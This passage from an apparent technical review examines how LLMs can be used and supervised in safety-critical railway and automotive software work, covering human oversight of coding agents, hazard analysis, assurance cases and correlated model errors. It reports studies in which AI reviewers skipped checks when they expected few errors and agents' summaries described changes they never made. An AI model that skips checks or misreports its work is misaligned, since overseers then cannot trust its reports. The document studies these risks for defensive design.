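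Users don't want constant interruptions either. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, although 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Milestones are a reasonable compromise if they are close together. If the agent changes all 40 modules before the first milestone, the supervisor faces the problem Bańka and Chudziak describe, a few errors hidden among a large amount of correct work.

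Trained safety engineers may notice more errors than the participants in these experiments did. The better programmers found more defects, and one participant admitted to checking less because the stakes were low. A team can measure its supervisors' detection rate by planting known errors in the agent's work. If a supervisor catches nine out of nine, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the detection rate for errors of that kind is above 70 per cent. Showing a rate above 95 per cent with the same confidence would require catching 59 out of 59. The team must remove every planted error afterwards, and the build system should block the release of any version that still contains one.

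An AI model could supervise instead of a person and would not get tired, but it may check nothing if it expects few errors. In an experiment described in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers caught every planted error when they looked up all nine lines of a draft. But in 96 per cent of reviews they looked up either all nine or none, depending on the error rate stated in the prompt. They switched from none to all when that rate was somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent, close to the point at which the costs given in the prompt made checking worthwhile. The team should therefore make the checks compulsory.

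False evidence can also mislead AI reviewers. Liu and Gao gave models C and C++ functions together with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. Notes falsely stating that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the reported fault and dispute it. An agent's message that "all tests passed" is a reassurance, so it is riskier than a false alarm if it is wrong. A model that replaced the supervisor would also be a tool that can fail to detect errors, so the project would have to classify it under the applicable standard.

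**Understanding** depends on the evidence the supervisor sees. For the renaming task, a summary such as "40 modules updated, all tests passed" would be correct but contain no sign of the fault. The supervisor needs to see the changed lines, and the reports should come directly from the checkers so that the agent cannot edit or summarise them. Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest showing which requirements the passing checks did not test. In this case, that list would include speed readings with measurement error, where the fault lies.

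The order in which the supervisor sees the evidence also matters. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see an automated review. The supervisor could record a first judgement, then read the AI reviewer's comments and the best argument that the change is wrong. Reviewers also see misplaced trust as a danger. When practitioners discussed reviewing LLM-written changes in the workshop described in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous" problems went to trust.

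More evidence takes longer to read, so the contract should give priority to evidence that would look different if the change were wrong. For a renaming task, a comparison of the compiled programs is more useful than a hundred pages of test logs.

**Time to respond** is the total time a supervisor takes to see an alert, understand it and stop the agent. If these take 15, 11 and 1 minutes, any step that the supervisor cannot undo must come at least 27 minutes after the alert or be approved first. An agent that makes six changes a minute will make another 162 in that time, so the undo function has to cover all of them. Restoring the agent's files does not correct any copies of the renamed modules that colleagues have already made, so the working copy should stay private.

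A 27-minute delay need not cancel the benefit of a fast agent, because it applies only to irreversible steps and the agent can continue with reversible work in the meantime. In the renaming task, the only irreversible step is loading the software onto a train, and the contract should require approval for that anyway.

Supervisors need the authority to stop the model without permission, because a supervisor who has to justify every stop to a project manager will wait for more evidence. The contract should state this right even though supervisors can usually press a stop button already, because a written right also protects them when an alert turns out to be false. The log should record every stop and whether it was justified. If a team has no unjustified stops over several months, its supervisors may be very good, but they are more likely to be hesitating too long.

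A more general objection is that supervision matters less because models make fewer errors every year. Suppose a new model produces 2 wrong artefacts in 1,000 instead of 20, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 35 per cent of them instead of 70. If the supervisor reviews every artefact, an average of 1.3 wrong artefacts per 1,000 get through instead of 6. But most of this improvement depends on the model's low error rate, so the team would need evidence for that rate on its own tasks.

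No study discussed here supports a detection rate close to what a SIL 4 function would need. Supervision is still useful for stopping runaway agents early and avoiding wasted work, and it may be sufficient where errors are easy to undo. For the braking function, the safety claim must depend on verifying the complete result before release.

### Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover most of the conditions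 for effective supervision, although Article 14 does not explicitly require that supervisors have enough time to respond.

Article 14 normally does not apply to an LLM in a development toolchain, because the LLM is not a high-risk system. The two main ways for an AI system to qualify as high-risk under the Act are to be a safety component of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or to have an intended use listed in Annex III. The Act defines a safety component as a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The LLM that edited the train's braking software is not a component of the train, and the braking software, although a safety component, is conventional software.

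Even the part of the Act's definition about dangerous failures applies only to components. This makes it difficult to argue for a broader reading on the grounds that an LLM's errors also endanger passengers and that the Act's purpose is to prevent such harm. A court could still adopt that reading, but a company planning its toolchain has little reason to expect it.

Even an AI system on board the train would not come directly under Article 14. For trains, cars and aircraft, the Act leaves such requirements to each sector's legislation, and the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts new rules under those laws. For some other products, such as lifts, Article 14 applies directly to AI in safety components.

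Two changes to a toolchain could bring it within the Act's high-risk rules. If a water company lets its development agent adjust the protection system of a working plant, the agent may become a safety component of critical infrastructure, which Annex III lists. Annex III also covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a team that uses an AI model to score how many planted errors each supervisor finds could be operating a high-risk system, even if the coding agent is not one. Using a conventional program to count the errors each supervisor finds avoids this problem.

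## Hazard analyses and assurance cases, which no checker can verify

Engineers write the hazard analysis before the specification, so a checker has nothing to compare it with. A model could list ways the train could run too fast but omit the case where a speed limit is missing, which was the hazard on the Cambrian line. Every entry on the list may still be correct, and a prover may still accept the code written from it.

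Similarly, a program can confirm that every claim in an assurance case has evidence attached, but it cannot judge whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, the case might claim that the brake always comes on in time and cite tests in which the speed never fluctuates. The program would accept this argument, even though the tests don't show that the brake comes on in time when the speed does fluctuate.

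None of the three patterns deals well with omitted hazards. LLM-in-the-loop needs a checker with a stated specification, and nobody can write a specification for "all the hazards". A specification front-end can turn a claim into a formula, but the formula omits whatever the claim omits. Under human-on-the-loop, the supervisor would have to notice a missing hazard with no changed line or alert to point to it.

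### Identifying and rating hazards

Engineers usually identify hazards in workshops, where they go through the system's functions and operating situations and ask what could go wrong in each. Under ISO 26262, they then rate every hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people can avoid the harm). A fixed table converts the three ratings into an ASIL, or into QM, the grade for events that need only ordinary quality management. Engineers can ask a model to propose the events, the ratings or both.

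The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built a Hazard Identification Tool that limits the model to a fixed sequence of steps. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* explains that the model first expands a short system description into a fuller one with requirements, and an engineer reviews both. After that review, the model proposes hazards using safety documents that the tool retrieves. In a small trial on collaborative manufacturing, the tool produced better and more clearly structured hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than a workshop, but its list was less complete than one that experts wrote alone. The summary does not name the model or give figures, so the size of the gap is unknown. The trial is still valuable because few studies compare such a tool with experts on completeness.

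Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested the rating step on a much larger scale. They collected 3,000 hazard cases from industrial car projects and gave 1,000 of them to nine models, including GPT-5.5. All the cases involve the same malfunction, unrequested drive force. Each model received the malfunction and the driving situation, and had to describe the hazardous event and rate it. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model can find a malfunction it hasn't been given.

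The models were poor at assigning ASILs. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common grades equally. A small set of simple rules scored 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A to C events wrongly graded as QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent.

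A conventional program can calculate the ASIL from the three ratings, so a team never needs a model for that step. The difficult part is choosing the ratings. In one case, a car was already slowing down and a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision, which led to ASIL B. The model rated the situation as almost uncontrollable, which led to ASIL D. That mistake would only waste money, but rating a situation as too controllable would remove safety requirements.

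Wu and colleagues conclude that the models describe hazards plausibly, but the scores are mixed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.98 out of 1 for naming the people at risk but only 0.20 for matching the experts' chain of events, which was still the best result. The low scores may be partly unfair to the models. In one published example, the experts' event takes place on a downhill road, but the scenario printed beside it doesn't mention a slope.

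### STPA and the value of empty slots

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to look for hazards. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system command which others and what feedback they receive. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe, called unsafe control actions. Finally, they look for loss scenarios that explain how each could come about. For the train's emergency brake command, the last two steps might produce:

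| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | A possible loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The computer does not brake a speeding train | A restarted server never sent the speed restriction |
| Given when it does harm | The computer stops the train in a burning tunnel | The computer receives no information about fires |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The brake comes on after the train has entered the curve | A noisy sensor keeps restarting the timer |
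| Too long or too short | The computer releases the brake while the train is still too fast | One low reading ends the command |

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that an analysis can grow quickly, from 20 commands to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They gave GPT-4o the control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes from the official STPA handbook and asked for 50 of each. Annotators rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios as correct and useful.

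The figure for loss scenarios is too high. The prompt also contained hazards from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. The annotators rated all 22 as correct and useful, although a satellite's communication error is irrelevant to wheel brakes. Excluding them leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example in training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not count what the model missed, so the trial measures how much of the output was usable but not how complete it was.

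STPA's regular structure makes one kind of omission detectable. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a conventional program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or justify leaving it out, so it cannot skip one unnoticed. But the model also writes the list of hazards and the control structure from which the program derives the slots. If the control structure omits the server that sends temporary speed restrictions, for example, the program creates no slots for that server, and the analysis still looks complete.

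Tetteh and colleagues also used their tool to analyse AI-assisted safety tools, including itself. The hazards include unlogged model calls, instructions that change between runs, and reports sent out with errors. The remedies largely match the clauses of an interface contract, such as pinned versions and a provenance log. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 worked from a description of the tool's design and together rediscovered 26 of its 29 governing principles, whereas a weaker pair of models found 15. The results were scored by keyword search, so a principle counted as found if the right words appeared. The test is still a rare attempt to measure omissions, and it suggests that a fixed structure cannot make up for a weak model.

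### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why an argument may fail. It can be evidence that directly contradicts a claim, such as a recorded run in which the brake came on too late. It can also undercut the step from evidence to claim, such as the fact that all the tests held the speed steady. In eliminative argumentation, engineers write defeaters into the assurance case and try to resolve each one. Their confidence grows with each defeater they resolve, and any they cannot resolve stays in the case as a residual risk. A model's task is to read the case and propose defeaters.

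*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two evaluations of this method. In the first, reviewers judged that about 52 per cent of 171 generated defeaters stated concretely what was wrong, where and why, and that about 5 per cent were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent. In the second, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and adopted about 32 per cent of its suggestions. About 23 per cent of the defeaters in that study came only from people and about 30 per cent only from the model.

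Adoption is a weak measure of value because experts disagree about what makes a good defeater. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two experts' ratings of Viger's 171 defeaters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Rohlinger and colleagues propose an automatic rater, which is more consistent than people but was trained on the easy cases, the defeaters that the experts had rated alike. It also rates how specific a defeater is, but a very specific doubt can still be irrelevant to safety.

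### Models as reviewers

A model can also review a finished assurance case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published cases, including one for an infusion pump. The models applied four criteria, including whether a reader can follow the argument and whether its premises justify its conclusion. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

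The reviews often contained sensible remarks. One by DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the infusion pump's case offered no evidence for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. But all four models also sometimes reported nonexistent problems or referred to parts of the case that did not exist. Their average grades were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (flawless) to 5 (useless), but their agreement on individual grades was close to chance, with kappa values between −0.16 and 0.15. These values are imprecise because there were few cases, but a team should not treat such a grade as a measurement.

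There was no list of known flaws to check the reviews against, so one researcher rated all 960 for how informative, coherent and useful they were. These ratings show that the reviews read well, but not how many serious flaws the models missed. Two of the four cases contained a known formal error: different elements had the same label. The models sometimes failed to list all the duplicates even when the prompt asked for them. A few lines of ordinary code would find every one, so it makes sense to have a program check the form of a case and ask the model only about its substance.

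### The NASA review

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA, asked whether research supports these uses. They found 14 publications proposing that models write arguments, look for defeaters or translate parts of an argument into formal notation. Only eight described a study of whether the proposal worked.

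Four publications describe testing models with quizzes. In one, the models had to say how many kinds of element a notation for safety arguments has and whether one element can have several children. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals on the internet, so the model may only be repeating them. Knowing the notation is also a small part of the job, because an engineer can draw a correct diagram that makes a false claim about the brakes.

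Six publications tested whether a model could reproduce something a person had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had identified. Graydon and Lehman give two reasons why such results may not carry over to real projects. The examples were published before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen the answers. Most were also small academic examples that leave out much of what a real aircraft project has to show. These comparisons also cannot measure whether a model finds defeaters that people overlooked.

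Graydon and Lehman's most important argument is that engineers remain part of the process when a model writes the safety argument, even though many of the publications justify automation by pointing out that people make mistakes. The engineers' task changes from working out whether the system is safe to judging a finished text that claims it is. Being good at the first task doesn't prove that an engineer is good at the second, and Graydon and Lehman point out that nobody knows how well people do the second. The experiments on supervising coding agents described earlier give little reason to expect that they do it well.

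They also doubt that a model would save much work beyond typing, because the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, which a team cannot automate. If models help because they have learned common patterns of argument and typical defeaters, engineers might do as well with a printed checklist.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies do not show the tools work. This does not mean the tools fail. The review could cover only models that existed by early 2025, but the objections to the study designs apply to any model.

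### The reply, and what later studies add

Supporters of these tools mostly answer that people should write the argument and use a model to challenge it. Viger argues that a mistaken defeater creates false doubt, whereas a mistaken claim creates false confidence. An engineer loses half an hour if a model wrongly flags the braking timer as faulty, but a real fault may reach the train if the model wrongly clears it. The practitioners in Viger's study found the tool especially useful as a sanity check after completing a first pass themselves.

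The argument is sound for a single defeater but weaker for a long list. If engineers reject two out of three suggestions, as in Viger's study, they may start to reject them too quickly. A list of easily answered objections can also make a case look better tested than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each one so that a reviewer can check them.

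Bloomfield tested LLMs as a second opinion by asking ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the claims in an engineering project's report. Their answers covered similar core risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements, and each included some that the other did not. Neither answer contained the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they included the general class it belongs to. Bloomfield also found the search somewhat addictive and warns that it can displace thinking.

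Bloomfield then used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, a method ecologists also use to count fish. If one list has n₁ entries, the other has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Bloomfield's estimate, described as speculative in the slides, was about 70 defeaters from a list of 40. The formula assumes that the lists are independent. For two independent lists of 20 hazards with 10 in common, the estimate is 40. If similar training data raises the overlap to 16, the estimate falls to 25, and the lists look far more complete than they are.

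Even counting the overlap is difficult. When models gave the same controllers different names, an early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement between them. Missed matches like these make the estimate too high. The other error makes it too low, and a team cannot tell which is larger, so the estimate cannot support a claim that a hazard list is complete.

Later studies meet some of the NASA objections:

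| Objection | Later evidence | Is it answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Models may have seen the examples | Wu and colleagues used cases from industrial projects | Yes for risk ratings, but they have released the data, so future models may train on it |
| The examples are too small | The same 3,000 cases | Partly; they cover one malfunction and no complete safety argument |
| A simpler method might do as well | Wu and colleagues compared the models with fixed rules | Partly; the rules beat some models, but nobody tested engineers with checklists |
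| Nobody has measured supervision | Viger observed eight practitioners with a defeater tool | No; the reported results do not show what they overlooked |

The wider literature has similar gaps. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on models in safety engineering, last updating their search in May 2026. Recurring problems included missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries and weak countermeasures. Many of the studies still relied on public or small examples. The reviewers propose tests on unpublished cases, with an expert analysis as the reference. This would at least let researchers count omissions, although the experts may have missed hazards too.

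### What engineers learn by writing the case

Even a model that wrote flawless assurance cases might leave engineers worse off. Bloomfield distinguishes between two kinds of struggle. Sometimes people produce a good case because they struggled with it and so learned how the system works and where it could fail. At other times they produce a good case despite struggling with unwieldy documents and tedious cross-references. A tool that removes the second kind of struggle saves money, but a tool that removes the first kind also removes the understanding that the case is supposed to demonstrate.

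Bloomfield refers to the safety principles for British nuclear sites, under which regulators expect a safety case to show that an organisation understands its own plant. If a model wrote the case and the engineers only approved it, the case could be accurate and still be poor evidence of their understanding. They would notice any gaps in that understanding when something unexpected happened or when they had to change the design.

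Writing a safety case by hand does not guarantee that an organisation will understand its system or retain what it knew, as the Cambrian supplier's poor design records show. Bloomfield's argument is plausible, but the talk includes no measurements of how much engineers learn from writing a case or how much of that they lose when they use a model to help write it.

Bloomfield accepts some automation. In one experimental tool, people choose and examine the theories behind an argument, which are general rules for when a type of evidence justifies a type of claim, and the tool assembles the case from them. For the braking function, engineers would still have to decide whether tests at a steady speed can ever justify a claim about a noisy sensor, while the software would handle the numbering, links and diagrams. An assessor could test the result by asking the engineers to explain, without consulting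 the document, what would happen if the speed sensor gave one low reading every 0.4 seconds.

### The Competence Shadow

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) tries to quantify what engineers lose when they start from a model's analysis. The "shadow" is what they fail to consider because that analysis has shaped their thinking. The paper compares the share of all safety issues that each of four ways of dividing the work would find.

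Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the issues and the model 65 per cent. If the model goes first and the engineer reviews its list, four effects reduce the engineer's ability to find what the model missed:

| Effect | Assumed share that remains |
|---|---|
| The model's list narrows what the engineer thinks of | 0.8 |
| The engineer spends most of the effort checking the list | 0.3 |
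| The engineer drops findings that the model does not support | 0.7 |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the model is fast | 0.6 |

Multiplying these factors leaves about 10 per cent of the engineer's normal ability. The engineer and the model together then find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 of the issues, or 68 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the engineer alone.

The arithmetic is right, but the result follows almost entirely from the four assumed values. Siddique chose them to be consistent with research on automation bias and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The calculation also assumes that an engineer with 30 per cent of the effort left for searching finds 30 per cent as much. The engineer would find more than that if people find the obvious issues first, but less if the issues that the model missed are the hardest ones.

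The comparison with the other arrangements is less secure than it looks. The right-hand column below applies Siddique's own formulas to slightly different conditions.

| Arrangement | Siddique's result | Under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, one engineer reviews | 68% | 73% with three reviewers |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, then merge their lists | 88% | 88% without the model |
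| Engineers analyse, model only formats and cross-references | 84% | 79% if the model strays into the analysis more often |
| Engineer first, then the model looks for gaps | 90% | 67% if the engineer also has 40% less time |

Working separately seems to help mainly because three engineers take part instead of one. With one engineer and the model, the formula gives 84 per cent, less than the engineer's 85 per cent alone. Merging a second list cannot remove anything from the first, so the assumed values are inconsistent. The advantage of letting the engineer go first depends on a full schedule. Siddique says time pressure applies to this arrangement too, but the formula omits it.

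The paper also wrongly states that reviewing a model's list is no worse than working alone if the model finds at least 74 per cent of the issues. Siddique's formula gives a threshold of about 84 per cent. A team whose model finds 78 per cent would pass the stated threshold, but by the same formula it would find only 80 per cent of the issues, compared with 85 per cent working alone.

The model is still useful for deciding what to measure. With Siddique's figures for the engineer and the AI, reviewing an AI-generated list does at least as well as analysis without one only if the engineer keeps at least 67 per cent of their normal ability to find what is missing. To test whether engineers do, researchers could take systems with hazards known from unpublished incidents, delete some of those hazards from the AI's list, and count how many the reviewers add. A second group would analyse the same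 systems without a list.

Siddique also identifies a gap in tool qualification. Every entry on a plausible but incomplete hazard list may be correct, so the list is not a malfunction in the usual sense, but it can make a reviewer less likely to find the missing hazards. Two hazard tables can also look identical even if engineers thought through one and merely accepted the other, so an assessor needs to know whether the engineers or the tool did the analysis first.

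For the braking function, the engineers could write their own hazard list, save a dated copy, and only then ask the model what they have missed. This loses much of the time the model could save, and the schedule has to allow for that. But the model cannot narrow the engineers' first list, and the assessor can compare the two versions to see which hazards came from the engineers and which from the model.

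## Combining the patterns in one toolchain

A team can use all three patterns in one toolchain, each for the work it suits. The illustrative chain below takes the braking requirement from a sentence to software on the train. None of the projects discussed here has run it in this form.

### From requirement to released code

The engineers first write their own hazard list and approve the requirement. A model then translates the sentence under a contract that requires every interpretation it can find, and returns the continuous formula and the cumulative one. A solver produces the noisy speed trace on which the two disagree. The signalling engineer decides that the brake must be on at 0.6 seconds in that trace, that "speed" means worst-case speed, and that the function must not brake in any other case. The requirement's owner rewrites the sentence to match: the function commands the brake exactly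 when at least six of the last ten readings put the worst-case speed more than 5 km/h above the limit. The owner then signs the corresponding formula.

Koch (2026) calls such a handover a conversation-to-contract gate in *Agentic Agile-V*, a proposed process for agent-written software and hardware. Long chats contain assumptions that people have since dropped, so Koch wants agents to work only from a reviewed brief.

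Next, a language model drafts the C code and a model checker examines it. The first draft keeps eleven readings in memory instead of ten. The checker returns a trace in which every second reading is too high. At 1.0 seconds, only five of the last ten readings are high, but the draft counts six and brakes. This draft would have passed if the formula had only required braking in some cases without forbidding it in all others. The second draft keeps ten readings, and the checker accepts it.

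A model from another vendor drafts the tests in a fresh session, using the rewritten sentence and the glossary but without access to the code. An engineer confirms the expected brake state for each speed trace. The team then plants errors in copies of the code, for example by using measured speed instead of worst-case speed, and adds a test for any error the existing tests miss. The tests run on the train's processor, so they also check the compiler's output.

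Finally, a supervised agent fits the module into the project, renames signals and updates the links between requirements and code. The earlier results apply only to the files the tools checked, so the build system repeats every check on the final files before a person approves the release.

| Boundary | Contract | Check | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence to formula (specification front-end) | Approved sentence and glossary in, all readings out | Parser and solver; an engineer judges speed traces | The formula means what the engineers intend |
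| Formula to code (LLM-in-the-loop) | One C file, no write access to the formula, five attempts | Model checker, coding rules, timing analysis | The source code satisfies the formula and runs in time |
| Sentence to tests (model drafts, engineer accepts) | Sentence and glossary in, code withheld | An engineer confirms expected results; tests must catch planted errors | The compiled program behaves as required on realistic readings |
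| Module to project (human-on-the-loop) | Listed tools in a private copy, no release | Supervisor, then all earlier checks on the final files | Integration has not changed the function |
| Project to train (human-in-the-loop) | Only accepted files with matching fingerprints | Build system and a named approver | The train runs the files that passed |

### One argument and its weakest premise

Together, the five claims support the conclusion that the software on the train commands the brake exactly when the accepted requirement calls for it. The argument also depends on two premises that aren't in the table: the conventional tools are reliable, and the requirement is right, which depends on a hazard analysis that no checker can verify. The argument doesn't depend on how good the models are, although worse models leave more errors for the checks to catch.

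The weakest claim in the table is that the formula means what the engineers intend. Only the separately written tests and the engineer's judgement of the traces can reveal a wrong formula, because the model checker and the build system cannot. Suppose a model translates 100 requirements and gets 12 wrong, roughly the error rate of Req2LTL. If the engineer misses a tenth of the wrong formulas and the tests also miss a tenth, one might expect both to miss 12 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.12 wrong formulas. That estimate is valid only if their misses are independent, and they may not be, because the engineer and the test-writing model both work from the same requirement sentence.

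### Why two checks can miss the same errors

Let p be the share of errors that each of two checks misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, the misses are independent. If it is 1, both checks miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0, this gives 0.01, or 1 per cent. For ρ = 0.3, it gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037, or 3.7 per cent. The second check then misses 37 per cent of the errors that the first check missed, instead of 10 per cent. In the example with 100 requirements, about 0.44 wrong formulas get past both checks, almost four times as many as under independence.

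A common cause is a single fault or misunderstanding that makes both checks fail, such as the software fault on the Cambrian line that affected both the upload and the display. Misses can also correlate without a common cause, because separate teams tend to find the same cases difficult. This is a classic explanation by Eckhardt and Lee, which Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. Suppose one error in ten is hard to spot, and each check misses 59 per cent of the hard errors and 4.5 per cent of the others, or about 10 per cent overall. Even if the two checks are independent for any given error, 3.7 per cent of errors get past both. A third check of the same kind reduces this to 2.1 per cent, whereas full independence would give 0.1 per cent.

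Littlewood and Miller extended this explanation to teams that use different methods. Such teams may find different cases difficult, and their failures can even be negatively correlated. This is a good argument for pairing a proof with tests on the real processor instead of adding a second proof or a second model.

Two models may agree more often than chance predicts simply because some questions are harder than others, without any deeper dependence between the models (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026). The cause of the agreement matters for explaining the models' behaviour but not for a safety case, because an error that both checks miss gets through whatever the cause.

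A team can estimate the correlation by planting errors and recording which checks catch each one. With 1,000 planted errors and p = 0.1, about 10 should get past both checks if the checks are independent, and about 37 if ρ is 0.3. With only 100, the expected numbers are 1 and about 4, and chance variation can easily hide a difference that small.

### One model for code and tests

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models test code they have written themselves. They collected faulty Python programs from five models and had each model write tests either in a continuing session, where it could see its faulty code, or in a fresh session with only the task description. The tests detected about 14 per cent of the faults in the continuing session and 25 per cent in the fresh one. Both rates are low partly because the researchers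 kept the faults that were hardest to expose.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and longer test suites did not help either. The tests ran more than 95 per cent of the code lines on average in both arrangements, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the quality of the expected results, because a model that has seen faulty code tends to write tests that confirm the fault.

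The example chain therefore withholds the code from the test-writing model. This removes one common cause, but the requirement remains another. If it still contained the phrase "for more than 0.5 seconds", a fresh session could easily produce the continuous reading again. A good description is also not enough to make the tests strong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that corrected LLM-written test suites found at most about 30 per cent of faults, even when the models had explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour.

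### Two models with similar training data

Using another vendor's model helps, but less than it would if the models failed independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. This time, five coding agents with 23 different models produced 69 versions in three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed an acceptance test ran on a million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

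The correlation ρ could be calculated for 158 pairs of versions from different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Many versions made the same mistake of using the circle through three points where the task needed the smallest circle containing them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

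*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement possible with independent failures, but only 24 per cent when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided most on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the permitted range. For the braking function, those would include readings at the threshold.

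Both experiments tested models as programmers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested them as reviewers, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining models. A cheaper model from another vendor was no better than the original. The same-model results are less certain because Song has no raw output for them.

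*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, a common figure for such dependence. Song cites a result of about 60 per cent on one leaderboard. This is not a correlation of 0.6 in the formula above, because it covers only cases where both models are wrong and so does not measure how often they fail together.

### A reviewer who reads the model's summary

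A reviewer who reads a model's explanation first can adopt the model's mistake. Suppose the model wrongly uses measured speed and writes in its summary that the code "compares the train's speed with the limit". The summary matches the code, so a reviewer guided by it will probably find nothing wrong.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers whether model-written conditions correctly described what short Python functions should return. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct conditions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than exact ones, and to higher confidence than no explanation. The conditions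 came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is better evidence about reviewers than about current models.

Summaries that contradict the code seem to be a smaller problem. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches in only 1.7 per cent of agents' change descriptions. Some of these described changes the agent had never made. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes citing a file and line for every claim in a summary and visibly marking doubtful claims. This would make mismatches easier to find, but it wouldn't help find errors in code that the summary describes accurately. In the example chain, the engineer therefore judges the speed traces before reading any explanation from the model.

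### Toolchains that others have proposed

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, proposes a far more automated chain. AI tools design the software architecture, write the code and test cases, and carry out reviews, covering the whole software part of ISO 26262. Slotosch classifies each AI tool and adds conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage, which leaves only a few human steps. Slotosch says the concept is primarily theoretical and lacks practical implementation experience.

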